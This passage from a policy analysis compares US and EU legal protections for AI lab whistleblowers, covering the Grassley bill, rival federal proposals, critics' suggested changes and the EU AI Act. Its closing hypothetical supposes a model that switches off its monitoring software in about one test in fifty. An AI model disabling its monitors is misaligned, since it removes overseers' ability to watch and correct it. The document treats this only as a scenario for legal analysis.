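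An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. Each side would have to prove the same things as in Kim's case under California law. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees.

The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but complaints to the Department of Labor would follow an aviation whistleblower law that normally gives employees only 90 days. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore miss the 90-day deadline.

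No contract or company policy could waive these rights or bind employees in advance to arbitrate their claims. A former OpenAI employee could therefore bring a retaliation case in open court despite the company's standard arbitration agreement. The bill does not expressly cancel confidentiality clauses, but suing someone for making a protected report would probably count as retaliation. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so a lab could still argue that an employee had obtained the evidence illegally.

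### Its status and the rival bills

The bill was not law in early December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill's referral to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions as the latest step. Twenty-two groups had written to that committee's chair in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

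In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There seems to be no report that either version includes the amendment.

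AI safety advocates have put other demands ahead of whistleblower protections. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about what a federal AI law should contain. They demanded binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and respect for state laws, and mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention (ARI, 2026).

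*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three rival proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which contained employee whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that draft's frontier oversight rules as a separate bill in July (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). It is unclear whether the whistleblower protections survived in Trahan's later revision, or whether the other two proposals contain anything similar.

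These bills could help staff even without such terms. If a federal law required a lab to test its models, California employees could report a skipped test as a violation under section 1102.5. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would also remain in force.

### What critics want to add, and the fear of leaks

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but find three gaps in it and similar proposals. First, the bill helps people only after they have spoken. A researcher who is still deciding whether to report may not know that the company's confidentiality clause is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose such a clause at all. An honest company would only have to add a clear exception to its contracts.

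Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) also object, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, that the bill covers only people the company pays. It would not protect unpaid academics or invited testers who find a serious flaw and then lose their access to the model. The same problem affects METR's staff, who work for METR and not the lab they are examining. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access under a written agreement.

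The third gap is equity. Double back pay may mean little to an engineer whose wealth is mostly in shares that the company can cancel or stop them from selling. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts disagree over how to value unvested shares, so the two groups of critics want the bill to mention equity expressly.

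Gitau and colleagues also worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was appropriate. They would delete the phrase, protect staff whose employers threaten their visas, and allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. Koch, who helped write both pieces, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so both are advocacy, but the bill's text supports their main criticisms.

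Companies have reasons to resist a broad law. An employee expecting dismissal for poor work could report a vague danger, then claim retaliation, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence to defend itself. The bill's definition of AI also reaches far beyond frontier labs, so many ordinary software companies would face such claims. The requirement that a danger be substantial and specific should exclude the weakest claims, and courts have decades of experience applying that phrase in cases about government employees.

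Leaks are a more serious concern. The bill would let an employee take a model's design to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, few of whom have staff who can judge it or computers secure enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator could read a secret aloud in the Senate without being sued. Congress could reduce this risk by naming a secure office to receive technical material, while still letting employees tell any member that a danger exists.

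Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect disclosures to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They admit that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Joshua Achiam's objection to the Right to Warn letter applies here too, because employees would decide for themselves when to publish, and nobody can take back a published method for defeating a model's safeguards. The proposal would be easier to defend if it protected the warning but not technical details that the public did not need.

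### Breaches of the EU's AI Act

The EU already protects some disclosures to the public. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, the Directive could protect people who reported an AI company's breach of another EU law, such as data protection rules.

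The gap in American law is narrower in the EU because the AI Act makes managing some dangers a legal duty. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee who reports that a lab has ignored such a risk is therefore reporting a possible breach of law. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will.

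The Directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

Someone can go public if they have already reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can also go public if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authorities would probably fail to deal with it, or that reporting to them would lead to retaliation.

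A person who meets the conditions isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The protection also covers trade secrets, and no contract can waive it. If the employer punishes the person, it has to prove it had another reason. Member states can offer more protection. France, for example, also protects reports of threats to the public interest even when no law has been broken.

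The Directive's main limitation for frontier lab staff is that its protection depends on where they work. A lab's employees in Dublin or Paris can rely on the national laws that implement the Directive. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would have trouble using EU law to stop an American employer from firing them. Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive, so Google DeepMind's London staff must rely on British law.

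### One warning under each set of rules

Suppose an engineer who builds coding tools at a San Francisco lab finds that the lab's next model can switch off the software that monitors it, and does so in about one test in fifty. Managers approve a partial fix and plan to release the model in two weeks. The lab has not lied to anyone, and its published safety framework does not require a better fix.

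The Defend Trade Secrets Act would probably not give the engineer immunity for sharing the test results with a federal official, because the engineer does not suspect a violation of law. Rule 21F-17 would not apply either. If the engineer learned that the lab had told investors the monitor could not fail, both could help the engineer take the results to the SEC. SB 53 probably would not protect a warning about the danger itself, since managing catastrophic risks is not part of the engineer's job.

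Under Grassley's bill, the engineer could report the results to a federal agency or a senator without identifying a broken law. A measured failure rate in a particular model is fairly specific evidence of danger. The lab's best defence would be that the partial fix was an appropriate response, an argument Gitau and colleagues want to remove. The bill would not protect the engineer for sending the results to METR or a newspaper.

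If the engineer worked in Dublin and the lab planned to sell the model in Europe, releasing it with a poor fix could breach the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The engineer could report this to the AI Office immediately. Talking to a newspaper before the release would be riskier, because the engineer could not wait three months for the authorities to act and would probably have to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. If a court found that the engineer had no reasonable grounds to believe that, the lab could dismiss them for talking to the newspaper, even though the report to the AI Office was protected.
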